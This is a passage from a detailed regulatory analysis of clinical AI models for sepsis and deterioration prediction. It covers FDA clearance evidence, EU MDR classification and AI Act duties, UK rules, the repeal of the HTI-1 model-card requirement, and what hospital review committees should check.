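A test by Prenosis suggests that its model may underestimate risk in patients with few test results, which gives hospitals more reason for caution. Prenosis took 305 patients with complete data and replaced all 10 optional inputs with estimates, according to Innolitics' copy of the later part of the summary. This moved 76 patients to a lower risk category and only 7 to a higher one, and the number of septic patients rated low-risk rose from 2 to 8. The test was an extreme case, since no patient in the study was missing more than seven inputs.

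Bayesian Health's device missed one of the company's own targets. The company had specified that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, which the FDA documents call positive and negative percent agreement. Specificity met the target at 89.5% (95% CI 88.8% to 90.2%). Sensitivity missed it at 79.4% (95% CI 74.2% to 84.6%), with even the point estimate below 80%.

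The FDA cleared the device on the "totality" of its performance, including the PPV of individual flags, which was 11.7% (221 of 1,895 flags were correct). According to the summary, only about 3% of these encounters involved sepsis, a lower share than among ImmunoScore's patients. This is a reasonable explanation for the PPV. A PPV of 12% is about four times the sepsis rate in Bayesian Health's study, but it would be worse than picking patients at random in ImmunoScore's, where 22% had sepsis. The low rate explains the missed target less well, because it does not by itself reduce sensitivity.

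The study also counted a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours before *or after* sepsis onset, so the 79.4% does not show how often the software gave advance warning.

### Subgroups and human factors

AgileMD reports that all five racial groups met its thresholds for AUROC and sensitivity. But in the past records, with the alert set at 93, sensitivity per score was 48% for Black patients and 52% for white patients. Specificity was about one point higher for Black patients, so the model flagged them less often both when they were about to deteriorate and when they were not. The gap is small, but a hospital could check for it in its own data.

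Bayesian Health found no significant differences between groups, but the study had only 233 encounters with sepsis, so a real difference of 10 percentage points could easily have gone undetected. A group that accounted for a fifth of those encounters would have about 47, and the margin of error around a sensitivity of 79% would be roughly 12 points either way.

Human factors testing checks whether the intended users can operate a device and understand its output. Only the ImmunoScore summary describes the test in detail. Prenosis recruited 15 nurses, 5 physicians, 5 physician assistants and 5 nurse practitioners, none of whom knew the product. At least a day after a training session, they looked at an image of the result screen by video call and answered questions about when the software had produced the score, what the risk category meant and what to do if there was no result. They could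 consult the manual.

This human factors testing shows that trained clinicians can read the screen. It does not measure overreliance, although the FDA lists such testing as a safeguard against it. Testing for overreliance would mean giving clinicians some wrong scores and seeing how often they followed them.

### Checking the claims to be "first"

MedTech Dive reported that ImmunoScore was the first AI tool the FDA had authorized to help predict and diagnose sepsis. The FDA had to create a class for it, which supports that report. However, the FDA had already cleared a sepsis risk product, the IntelliSep blood test, in December 2022.

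Two years after ImmunoScore, Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring* reported Bayesian Health's claim to have the first continuous AI sepsis monitor. This claim is also accurate, since Innolitics' *Software Device To Aid In The Prediction Or Diagnosis Of Sepsis* lists only two products in the class and the other, ImmunoScore, is not for continuous monitoring. The epocrates headline about the "first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can" overstates the evidence, because the study did not compare when the tool flagged sepsis with when clinicians first suspected it.

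### Changing a model after clearance

A maker may want to retrain its model as patients and record systems change. The FDA (2024) explained in a letter to CLEW Medical that a cleared device needs a new 510(k) for a major change to its intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Selling the changed device without that submission breaks the law. The maker must still review and document smaller changes under its quality system.

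Offering eCART for children or intensive care patients would change its intended use. Retraining it so that patients receive different scores would probably count as a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, while correcting a spelling mistake on the screen would not.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review some changes in advance. The maker can then make those changes without a new 510(k), as long as it follows the plan. The FDA cleared one for CLEWICU in January 2024, under number K233216. CLEWICU has one model that predicts unstable circulation within the next eight hours and another that identifies patients at low risk. A PCCP has three parts:

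- **Description of changes.** This lists what the maker may alter. CLEW may retrain its models for hospitals that record fewer, additional or less frequent data. It may also retrain them on new data to improve sensitivity.
- **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, and what results it must achieve. CLEW must use separate data for training and testing. The test patients must come from at least three geographically diverse sites, with no site supplying more than half the data. The instability model needs a sensitivity of at least 60% and a PPV of at least 10%, with the PPV target adjusted for how common the event is. The low-risk model needs a sensitivity of at least 25% and a specificity of at least 90%.
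- **Impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. CLEW's public summary has no separate assessment, but the company commits to leaving the intended use, the user interface and the criteria for notifications unchanged.

Suppose a hospital does not record one of the model's 50 inputs. CLEW retrains the instability model without it and tests the new version on 10,000 stays from three distant hospitals (5,000, 3,000 and 2,000). If sensitivity is 63% and PPV is 12%, CLEW can install the new version without another 510(k). A version with 57% sensitivity would not meet the plan's criteria. The plan does not cover use on general wards, because CLEWICU is only for critical care.

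Anyone judging a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) should check whether its performance targets apply to the central estimate or to the whole confidence interval. CLEW's original targets applied to the central estimate, so a sensitivity of 63% passed in one of its two test datasets even though the lower end of the confidence interval was 59%. That result would have failed under the stricter kind of rule that Bayesian Health set for itself, which requires the whole interval to be above the target.

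Neither eCART nor the Bayesian Health device has a PCCP, according to the database entries *K233253 eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite (“eCART”)* and FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*. This limits the changes a hospital can request from either vendor. If a hospital asked Bayesian Health to retrain its cleared model on local records, as Epic allows with its uncleared sepsis model, the company would probably need a new 510(k) first.

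### What clearance does not establish

Clearance does not show that a model will be accurate at a particular hospital, so the hospital has to test for local problems itself. The three companies each tested their products at three or four hospitals or health systems, and a buyer's patients, laboratory practices and record system may differ. For example, eCART uses vital signs only after a health professional has confirmed them in the record. If nurses on a ward confirm readings an hour late, its scores will also be an hour late, however accurate they were in AgileMD's study.

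Clearance also does not show that the software saves lives. All three summaries compare the software's output with patients' outcomes, but none compares patients treated with and without the software. The FDA concluded that ImmunoScore's "probable benefits" outweigh its risks, partly because earlier notification allows earlier treatment. That is plausible, but Prenosis's study did not test it. A separate study of TREWS examined deaths, but Bayesian Health's 510(k) summary does not include it as evidence.

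### Medicare's extra payment

Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, generally pays hospitals a set amount for each type of stay. Through a New Technology Add-on Payment, it pays extra toward the cost of a qualifying new product. Bayesian Health (2026) announced on September 2 that its sepsis device had been approved for this payment.

The announcement came a month after the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, published its final hospital payment rule for fiscal 2027 (*FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page*, August 4, 2026). CMS approved 19 new technologies for add-on payments that year, 16 of them through an "alternative pathway", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). That pathway is open to products the FDA has designated as Breakthrough Devices. Ropes & Gray's *CMS and FDA Propose Major Changes for Breakthrough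 Devices* (2026) explains that these products can qualify without demonstrating substantial clinical improvement. Applicants had to show only that the technology was costly enough, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026). An add-on payment is therefore not proof that a product helps patients.

CMS is closing the alternative pathway, starting with applications for fiscal 2028. From then on, companies applying for a sepsis or deterioration model will have to show a substantial clinical improvement, which the FDA does not require for 510(k) clearance.

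## What the European Union and the United Kingdom require

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing, predicting or monitoring disease in individual patients. It has no equivalent of the four US criteria for decision support, so a maker cannot avoid regulation by showing that clinicians have time to check its software's reasoning.

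*Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025), from the Medical Device Coordination Group of member state representatives, includes an example close to a deterioration model. The software combines breathing rate, heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation into a risk score that triggers care meant to reduce transfers to intensive care, and the group considers it a medical device. NEWS uses all four measurements, so an electronic NEWS calculator that summons staff probably counts as well. Building the score into a record system doesn't change its status, because generating alarms from a patient's measurements is a medical purpose even though storing records is not.

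### The class of a deterioration alert

The MDR has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest. Rule 11 classifies software by the harm that a decision based on its output could cause.

| Software's purpose | Possible harm | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Informing decisions about diagnosis or treatment | Death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| | Serious deterioration or surgery | IIb |
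| | Anything less | IIa |
| Monitoring the body's processes | Immediate danger if a vital sign changes | IIb |
| | Anything less | IIa |
| Anything else | | I |

Read literally, the rule puts a deterioration alert in Class III. If the software fails to flag the woman with pneumonia and the team arrives late, she could die. But the same is true of a great deal of hospital software, and the Medical Device Coordination Group reads the rule more narrowly. It asks what harm is "reasonably likely" if the output is wrong, and offers a table adapted from an international framework:

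| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives management | Software informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Other | IIa | IIa | IIa |

An alert that a patient may need intensive care within 24 hours is Class IIb, because such a patient is in a critical condition and the alert drives her management. It determines what staff do next without diagnosing her, and the international framework counts spotting early signs of disease as driving management.

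A maker hoping for Class IIa could say that its alert merely informs staff, but that is hard to defend when the message is an instruction for a nurse to go to the bedside. If the maker called the product a vital signs monitor, the monitoring part of Rule 11 would put it back in Class IIb. A sepsis product could even be placed in Class III if its maker claims that it diagnoses sepsis, because the group puts software that diagnoses acute stroke from images to guide treatment in that class. The group's guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Rule 11 means, so Class IIb is likely but not certain.

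The 90-day mortality estimate from the US example would also need outside review in the EU, because it informs a decision about a patient well enough to go home and is therefore Class IIa. The FDA would probably not regulate it.

### Notified bodies, clinical evaluation and follow-up

Every device in Class IIa or above needs a certificate from a notified body, an organization that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, which audits the maker's quality management system and reviews the device's technical documentation, including the risk analysis, software testing and clinical evidence. The notified body reviews this documentation for every Class III device, but for Class IIb software it may review a representative product from each group of similar devices. The maker then adds the CE mark, followed by the notified body's four-digit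 number. A certificate lasts up to five years, and the notified body audits the maker at least once a year.

The clinical evidence goes into a clinical evaluation, which the maker must keep up to date. Under EU guidance from 2020, the evaluation of software has three parts:

- **Scientific basis.** The maker shows that the output relates to the condition, for example that fast breathing and low blood pressure precede transfers to intensive care.
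- **Technical performance.** It shows that the software computes the right score from real hospital data, including late or missing readings.
- **Clinical performance.** It shows that the score works for the intended patients, using measures such as sensitivity and PPV.

The maker must also show that the benefits outweigh the risks. In principle this is a broader test than substantial equivalence to an older device, but Class IIb software does not need a randomized trial to meet it. The notified body may accept an analysis of past records as sufficient evidence, so a CE mark, like FDA clearance, does not prove that alerts save lives.

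The EU requires more of the maker after the sale than the US does. The maker must run a post-market surveillance plan, actively collect data on clinical performance and, for a Class IIb device, update a safety report at least once a year. It must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient died or unexpectedly became much worse. The FDA's special controls for eCART's class do not require ongoing checks of accuracy.

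A buyer should also check the certificate's date. FDAnews' *AlgoDx's Intensive Care Sepsis Algorithm Receives European OK* (2021) reported a CE mark for NAVOY Sepsis on May 7, 2021, less than three weeks before the MDR took effect. That mark shows that the product met the older directive, but not which class it belongs to under Rule 11. Transitional rules let makers keep selling many such products until the end of 2028, as long as the makers don't change the products significantly and meet other conditions. The hospital can ask for the MDR certificate.

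### When a hospital may build its own model

Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a hospital make and use its own device without a CE mark or a notified body. The hospital must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, and it must satisfy all of these conditions:

1. It does not transfer the device to another legal entity.
2. It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
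3. It justifies in writing why no equivalent product on the market can meet its patients' specific needs, or meet them well enough.
4. It gives the national authority information about the device on request.
5. It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and any safety requirement the device does not fully meet, with reasons.
6. It documents the design, manufacture, purpose and performance in enough detail for the authority to check them, and follows that documentation.
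7. It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.

The exemption does not cover manufacture on an industrial scale, and a member state may add restrictions of its own.

The third condition is the hardest to meet for a deterioration model, because hospitals can already buy several such models. A lower price would not satisfy it, but a direct comparison might. For example, a cancer hospital could run a commercial model and its own on the same past admissions, with thresholds set so that both produce the same number of alerts. If the commercial model catches 50 of 100 deteriorating patients and the hospital's catches 68, the hospital has a case based on its patients' needs. The case would be weak if the commercial model caught 64.

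Under the first condition, a hospital group that is a single legal entity can use the model at all its sites but cannot share it with an independent hospital, even for free.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs review by a notified body. A commercial deterioration model in Class IIa or above is therefore high-risk if it uses machine learning. A model that a hospital builds under Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation appears not to be high-risk under this rule, because no notified body reviews it.

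The MDR already requires makers to manage risk, and the AI Act extends this duty to risks specific to AI. The maker must keep identifying risks throughout the product's life, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as staff who stop taking observations because the software has not raised an alert. The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the patients and setting, and the maker must check for biases that could harm patients. For example, a company that trained its model in a US hospital would have to consider whether nurses in an Italian hospital measure breathing as often.

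The software must also keep automatic logs. For the woman with pneumonia, a useful log would record when each score appeared, which readings went into it and whether the alert reached a phone. Without this record, nobody could later tell a wrong prediction from an alert that never arrived. To allow human oversight, makers must design the product so that staff can understand its limits, notice malfunctions and overrule it. The Act also requires makers to help users stay aware of automation bias, which the FDA treats as a reason to regulate urgent alerts.

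The hospital has duties of its own as the "deployer", the Act's term for an organization that uses an AI system. It must:

- follow the maker's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the training, competence and authority to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls suit the model's purpose;
- monitor the system, tell the maker and the authorities about risks or serious incidents, and suspend use if the system may be dangerous;
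- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell affected staff and their representatives before introducing the system.

A hospital that substantially modifies the software can also take on the maker's duties. Retraining a purchased model on local records could count as such a modification, so the hospital should get the vendor's written agreement and preferably have the vendor do the retraining.

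### The postponement and the unfinished revision

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the start of the high-risk duties for medical devices by a year, to August 2, 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms that this date applies to medical devices. The other new deadline, December 2, 2027, applies to uses that the Act lists separately in its Annex III, such as hiring and education.

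That list also includes triage of emergency patients, so a sepsis model that ranks patients in an emergency department could be high-risk on both grounds. The Omnibus clarifies that the maker of such a product follows the medical device assessment procedure, but it does not specify which date takes priority. The cautious course is to prepare for 2027.

A maker that sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements until it changes the design significantly. But makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design has not changed. The text does not make clear whether a publicly run hospital counts as a public authority, so such a hospital would be wise to assume that it does.

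Hospitals must already take measures to help their staff understand the AI systems they use, although the Omnibus removed the obligation to guarantee a particular level of understanding.

The European Union also instructed the Commission, its executive arm, to specify by August 2, 2027 where device makers can skip AI Act duties that the MDR already covers. This power extends to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act. The Commission cannot use this power to relieve hospitals of their duties as deployers, because those are in Article 26.

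The MDR itself may change too. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out changes that would broadly simplify the device rules. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) explains that a revised Rule 11 would lower the class of some software, and that products dropping to the lowest class would no longer need a notified body. A deterioration alert probably would not drop that far, since it concerns patients in immediate danger. COCIR, an industry association, objects in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that the terms that would decide an alert's class, "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing", remain too open to interpretation.

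The Commission also wanted to remove devices from most of the AI Act. Parliament and the member states rejected this in their Omnibus agreement of May 7, 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, Taylor Wessing expects the argument over duplicated rules to continue in the MDR revision. The revision was still a proposal in mid-2026, so a maker should plan for the existing Rule 11 and check the revision's status before applying for a certificate.

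### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Northern Ireland follows the EU's MDR, while Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from the EU's older directives. The 2002 regulations have no equivalent of the MDR's Rule 11. They put software that allows direct diagnosis or monitors vital processes in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if a change in those processes could put the patient in immediate danger. Most other software is in Class I, where the maker itself declares that the product complies and registers it with the MHRA.

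This leaves room for the maker of a deterioration model to argue that software predicting future risk from existing records neither diagnoses nor monitors, and so belongs in Class I. Since 2022, the MHRA has planned to adopt classes closer to the international framework on which the EU's table is based. Many Class I products would then move to a higher class and need review by an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body. Great Britain has also accepted CE-marked devices under transitional arrangements, so a device with an MDR certificate can be sold in both markets.

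Health IT used in NHS hospitals in England is subject to two clinical safety standards, whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the maker, and DCB0160 applies to the organization that deploys it. Each standard requires the organization to appoint a clinical safety officer (a registered clinician trained in risk management), keep a hazard log, and write a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. A hospital that builds its own model must meet both standards.

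A hazard log might include a case in which the link carrying vital signs to the software fails at 10 a.m. and the screen still shows a woman with pneumonia as low-risk at noon.

| | Maker (DCB0129) | Hospital (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Software displays an old score without a warning | Nobody on the ward knows that the link has failed |
| Control | Show the time of the last reading and gray out scores that are too old | Keep up routine NEWS observations and name someone to call |
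| Evidence | Test with the data feed disconnected | Rehearse a failure on one ward before going live |

The hospital cannot copy the maker's safety case, because the second column depends on the hospital's own staffing and routines. A reviewer assessing the hospital's work should look for hazards that only that hospital could have identified.

Broader changes to UK rules may follow from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure does not measure opinion in the NHS as a whole.

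The Commission published its recommendations on September 10, 2026. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), new AI models would first get a restricted authorization, comparable to a learner driver's "L-plates", and would get a fuller one if they performed well under close supervision. The Commission also recommends continuous monitoring of devices in use, a public way to look up safety problems with a specific product, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

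Staged authorization would suit deterioration models because their results depend heavily on the ward where they are used, but it would also give hospitals much of the work. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, called the NHS's capacity to implement and monitor these tools "the real test". None of this is law yet, and the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says a separate response from across government will follow.

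### One product, three routes

DeepCARS, from the South Korean company VUNO, uses vital signs to estimate a ward patient's risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. Gullapalli (2025) reported in *VUNO’s cardiac arrest risk monitoring system gains EU and UK certification* that DeepCARS had obtained an MDR certificate and the UKCA mark, Great Britain's equivalent of the CE mark. The FDA had named it a Breakthrough Device in 2023 and was still reviewing it.

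| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a device? | Yes: repeated vital signs and an urgent alert | Yes: it predicts a medical event | Yes |
| Likely class | II, like eCART | IIb | I to IIb, depending on how the MHRA reads the old rules |
| Review before sale | FDA reviews the product itself | Notified body audits the maker and may sample its products | Approved body, or none in Class I |
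| Public evidence | Summary with accuracy figures | No summary required for Class IIb | No summary required |
| After sale | Adverse event reports | Yearly safety report and continuing clinical follow-up | Incident reports and surveillance, with periodic reports above Class I |
| Hospital's duties before use | None from the FDA | Deployer duties from August 2028, unless the design is exempt | Safety case under DCB0160 in NHS England hospitals |

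The United States requires the most public disclosure before a device is sold. If the FDA clears DeepCARS through a 510(k), any hospital will be able to read a summary of its test results. A hospital in Madrid has to ask VUNO for the clinical evaluation, and should make receiving it a condition of buying.

The EU has the strictest rules for devices after they are sold, but the current design of VUNO's DeepCARS is exempt from the AI Act's new high-risk requirements because it was on the market before August 2028. This exemption is subject to the 2030 deadline for public authorities. A significant redesign after August 2028 would end the exemption and could also require the notified body's approval under the MDR. In the United States, a similar change could require a new 510(k) unless a predetermined change control plan covered it.

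England requires the most of hospitals. Before nurses receive any alerts, a hospital must appoint a safety officer, assess the hazards on its own wards and finish its safety case. These duties apply even if an approved body has reviewed the product. A four-digit number beside the UKCA mark identifies that body. Without the number, the mark does not show that anyone outside the company reviewed the product, because makers of Class I devices apply the mark themselves.

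## What a hospital's review committee needs before it approves a model

FDA clearance lets a company sell a deterioration model, but a hospital's own review committee decides whether to use it. The committee usually includes physicians, nurses, data analysts, patient safety staff and a lawyer. It often has to judge models that no regulator has examined, such as the Epic Deterioration Index.

A careful committee first approves a silent run, in which the model scores current patients but staff don't see the scores, and approves alerts only after reading the results. It bases the first decision mostly on what the developer discloses. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required electronic health record companies to disclose a good deal of information, but that requirement ends on December 28, 2026.

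### The 31 source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification program for electronic record software. Companies join voluntarily, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programs, and more than 96% of hospitals use it, according to the National Law Review. In January 2024, ONC issued the HTI-1 rule, which added conditions for certified software that includes predictive tools. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls the rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified software.

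The rule covers technology based on "algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data", according to the definition quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This includes the Epic Sepsis Model but probably not NEWS, because a committee chose its point values.

From January 2025, electronic health record companies had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool. People often call the resulting display a model card. The regulation sorts the attributes into nine groups.

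| Group | Number | What the developer discloses | What the committee can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, funding source, the value produced and its type | Whether a score of 65 is a risk or only a ranking |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions | Whether the model suits the wards where the hospital wants it |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid; known risks and limits | Whether the hospital's plan includes one of those uses |
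| Development | 4 | Who was in the training data and how well they represent the intended patients; use of traits such as race, sex and age as inputs | Whether the training patients resemble the hospital's own |
| Fairness process | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and reduce bias | Whether the developer corrected differences between groups or only measured them |
| External validation | 4 | Where, how, by whom and on which patients someone tested the model outside its training source | Whether anyone independent tested it in a similar hospital |
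| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness in data from the training source and from elsewhere; studies of patient outcomes | How much accuracy falls in new hospitals |
| Maintenance | 4 | How the developer monitors accuracy and fairness; results in local data | Who would notice if the model got worse |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the model and corrects problems | Whether the version under review will still be running next year |

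The performance section of a model card is often the most informative. If the card reports an AUROC of 0.85 in the training hospitals and 0.72 elsewhere, the committee should plan for a figure near 0.72 until it has results from its own hospital.

HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy. A developer could mark external validation, outcome studies and local results as unavailable, and so comply with a card whose most important entries were empty. As the Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach* explains, each developer chose how to present the information, which made it harder to compare two companies' models.

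The rule's other duty was risk management. The developer had to analyze and reduce risks to each tool's validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. It also had to set policies for the data it used and publish a summary of these practices.

Both duties applied to tools that the record company supplied, and generally not to other companies' products, so AgileMD did not have to produce a card for eCART. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, a guide for academic medical centers, says that a hospital that builds its own model takes on the developer's obligations. That is doubtful, because ONC describes the risk management duty as covering tools "supplied by health IT developers as part of their product". Still, the guide's intake checklist for clinical AI tools requires the 31 attributes, and a committee can sensibly require them too, whoever built the model.

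AgileMD publishes a model card for eCART in a registry run by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. The card, *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*, covers the same patients as the FDA clearance. Its summary gives AUROCs from two studies but not the sensitivity or PPV, so a committee cannot use it to work out how many alerts nurses would receive. The committee needs the FDA summary for that.

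The card also describes eCART as validated across all ages, sexes and races. A committee should ask for the figures behind that claim, because "validated" can mean that the model was equally accurate in every group or only that someone measured its accuracy in each one.

### Why ONC withdrew the requirement

In the Federal Register (2025), ONC proposed on December 29 to end both duties, less than a year after they began to apply. It made the change final in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule known as HTI-5, published on October 28, 2026. Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after publication.

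ONC proposed eliminating 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, according to the California Attorney General's comment on the proposal (2026), but the final rule eliminates only 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC dropped many of its proposed cuts but kept the one to model cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the requirements removed, which are to display source attributes, manage risk, and keep both up to date. The $1.55 billion is ONC's estimate of savings from the whole rule.

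In the proposal, ONC argued mainly that the cards had done no visible good. Developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or the technical background to use them. ONC knew of no public evidence that anyone had opened or edited a source attribute, or that the cards had led a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on local data. In HTI-1, it had projected savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from hospitals using better sepsis models, but it now concluded that the benefits were not appearing.

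This evidence is weak. Hospitals rarely publish their committees' minutes, and a ten-year saving would barely show in the first year. The EHR Association, whose members had to produce the cards, claimed that clinicians ignored them. The claim is still plausible, since a nurse who has just received an alert is unlikely to stop and read about training data.

ONC also cited a January 2025 executive order that told agencies to review actions taken under the previous administration's AI order, whose aims ONC considered close to those of HTI-1. It also cited complaints from health record companies that they had duties other companies selling similar AI did not. The complaint is accurate, as eCART shows, and ONC acknowledged that its authority was too limited to treat all such products alike. But repeal makes the treatment more equal only by giving committees less information about the health record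 companies' models.

In the final rule, ONC repeated that clinicians rarely opened the cards and argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC added that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards, and some commenters replied that the real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement.

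The commenters' point is strong for deterioration models, because a committee chooses the model and threshold weeks or months before any nurse sees an alert. ONC's reliance on the FDA is less convincing, because the FDA publishes evidence only for products it has cleared or otherwise authorized.

| Model | Card under HTI-1 | Public FDA summary | What a committee can use from December 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
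| Epic Deterioration Index | Required | None | Whatever Epic publishes or agrees to provide |
| eCART | Generally not required | Yes | FDA summary, labeling and AgileMD's voluntary card |
| Hospital's own model | Generally not required | None | The hospital's own documents |

The repeal therefore matters most for uncleared models from record companies, which are also the ones many hospitals already have.

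Hospitals should not assume that vendors will keep publishing the cards. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed parts of HTI-5 on the day ONC released it, but its statement did not commit to continuing them. Oracle (2024) described a "Health Model Card" for users of its record software and internal documents such as a data assessment, a model evaluation and an operations plan. A committee can ask for those documents by name, but Oracle wrote this while the old rule was in place, so that description is not a commitment for 2027. Before December 28, a hospital should save the current card for every model it uses. It should also ask each vendor in writing what it will keep up to date.

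### The duty to look for discrimination

The nondiscrimination rule that ONC pointed to, 45 CFR 92.210, binds the hospital rather than the vendor. The Office for Civil Rights, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, issued it in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It applies to health programs that receive federal money, including Medicare payments, and so to nearly every hospital. It has three parts:

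1. The hospital must not discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of "patient care decision support tools".
2. It must make reasonable efforts, on a continuing basis, to identify tools with inputs that measure any of those traits.
3. For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

These tools include anything, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, so both eCART and a paper NEWS chart count. Under the second part, a hospital must identify eCART and address the risk because age is one of its inputs. NEWS uses none of the listed traits, so only the general ban applies to it.

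A hospital's use of the score is discriminatory if it leaves one group with worse care for no good clinical reason. Using age as an input is not discriminatory in itself, because age can help predict a patient's risk, and a model without it might be less accurate for older patients.

The regulation does not define "reasonable efforts". When it issued the rule, the Office for Civil Rights explained that it would consider:

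- the hospital's size and resources;
- whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended or customized it;
- whether the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination, or the hospital had found a listed trait among the inputs;
- whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools, such as questioning developers, reading the research or reviewing complaints.

A large academic hospital that has retrained a sepsis model on its own records should expect more detailed questions than a 25-bed rural hospital that uses a model's standard settings. But even the small hospital would struggle to justify not keeping a list of the tools it uses.

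A short file for each model would cover most of this. It should record which inputs measure a listed trait, what the vendor reported about differences between groups, what the hospital's own subgroup test found, and what the hospital did about it. If the test shows that the model misses more deteriorating patients in one group, the hospital might ask the vendor for a correction and meanwhile remind staff not to skip observations because of a low score. If the file records a gap but no response, it would be evidence against the hospital.

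The repeal of HTI-1 makes the second part harder to carry out. From December 28, the certification program no longer requires the record company to disclose in a model card whether the tool uses race, sex, age and similar traits as inputs, but the hospital still has to find this out.

The second and third parts have applied since May 1, 2025. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider rule's extension of sex discrimination to gender identity, but left in place the duty to check tools for the other traits. In November 2026, Nonalgorithmic described the nondiscrimination rule as the only remaining federal minimum requirement for tools in the record that fall outside FDA review.

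State AI laws often do not cover a risk score that only staff see. California's AB 3030, for example, covers messages that generative AI writes to patients. Texas's SB 1188, whose AI provisions took effect in September 2025, goes further. It requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record. It is unclear whether a risk score alone counts as such a recommendation, but a Texas hospital can avoid the question by telling patients about the model at admission.

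### What accreditation adds

The Joint Commission, the best-known accreditor of US hospitals, issued voluntary guidance with CHAI in September 2025, titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, ongoing quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* calls it the first formal framework of its kind from a US health care accreditation body.

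The elements are general, so a committee has to decide what each one requires for a particular model. For a deterioration model, governance should include naming a person who can stop the alerts at any hour. Safety reporting should include a way for nurses to report that a patient collapsed without an alert. A reviewer can check both in a few minutes by asking staff on the ward.

The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification. It covers a hospital's AI governance, not individual products, so a certified hospital could still be running an inaccurate model. Baker Donelson, a law firm, suggests that certification may be useful evidence in lawsuits and regulatory reviews, and that hospitals without a comparable framework may face closer scrutiny as these standards spread. In May 2026, CHAI added playbooks that turn the principles into steps and baseline controls, which will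 probably help a small hospital with no AI staff more than the certificate would.

### Which hospitals test their models

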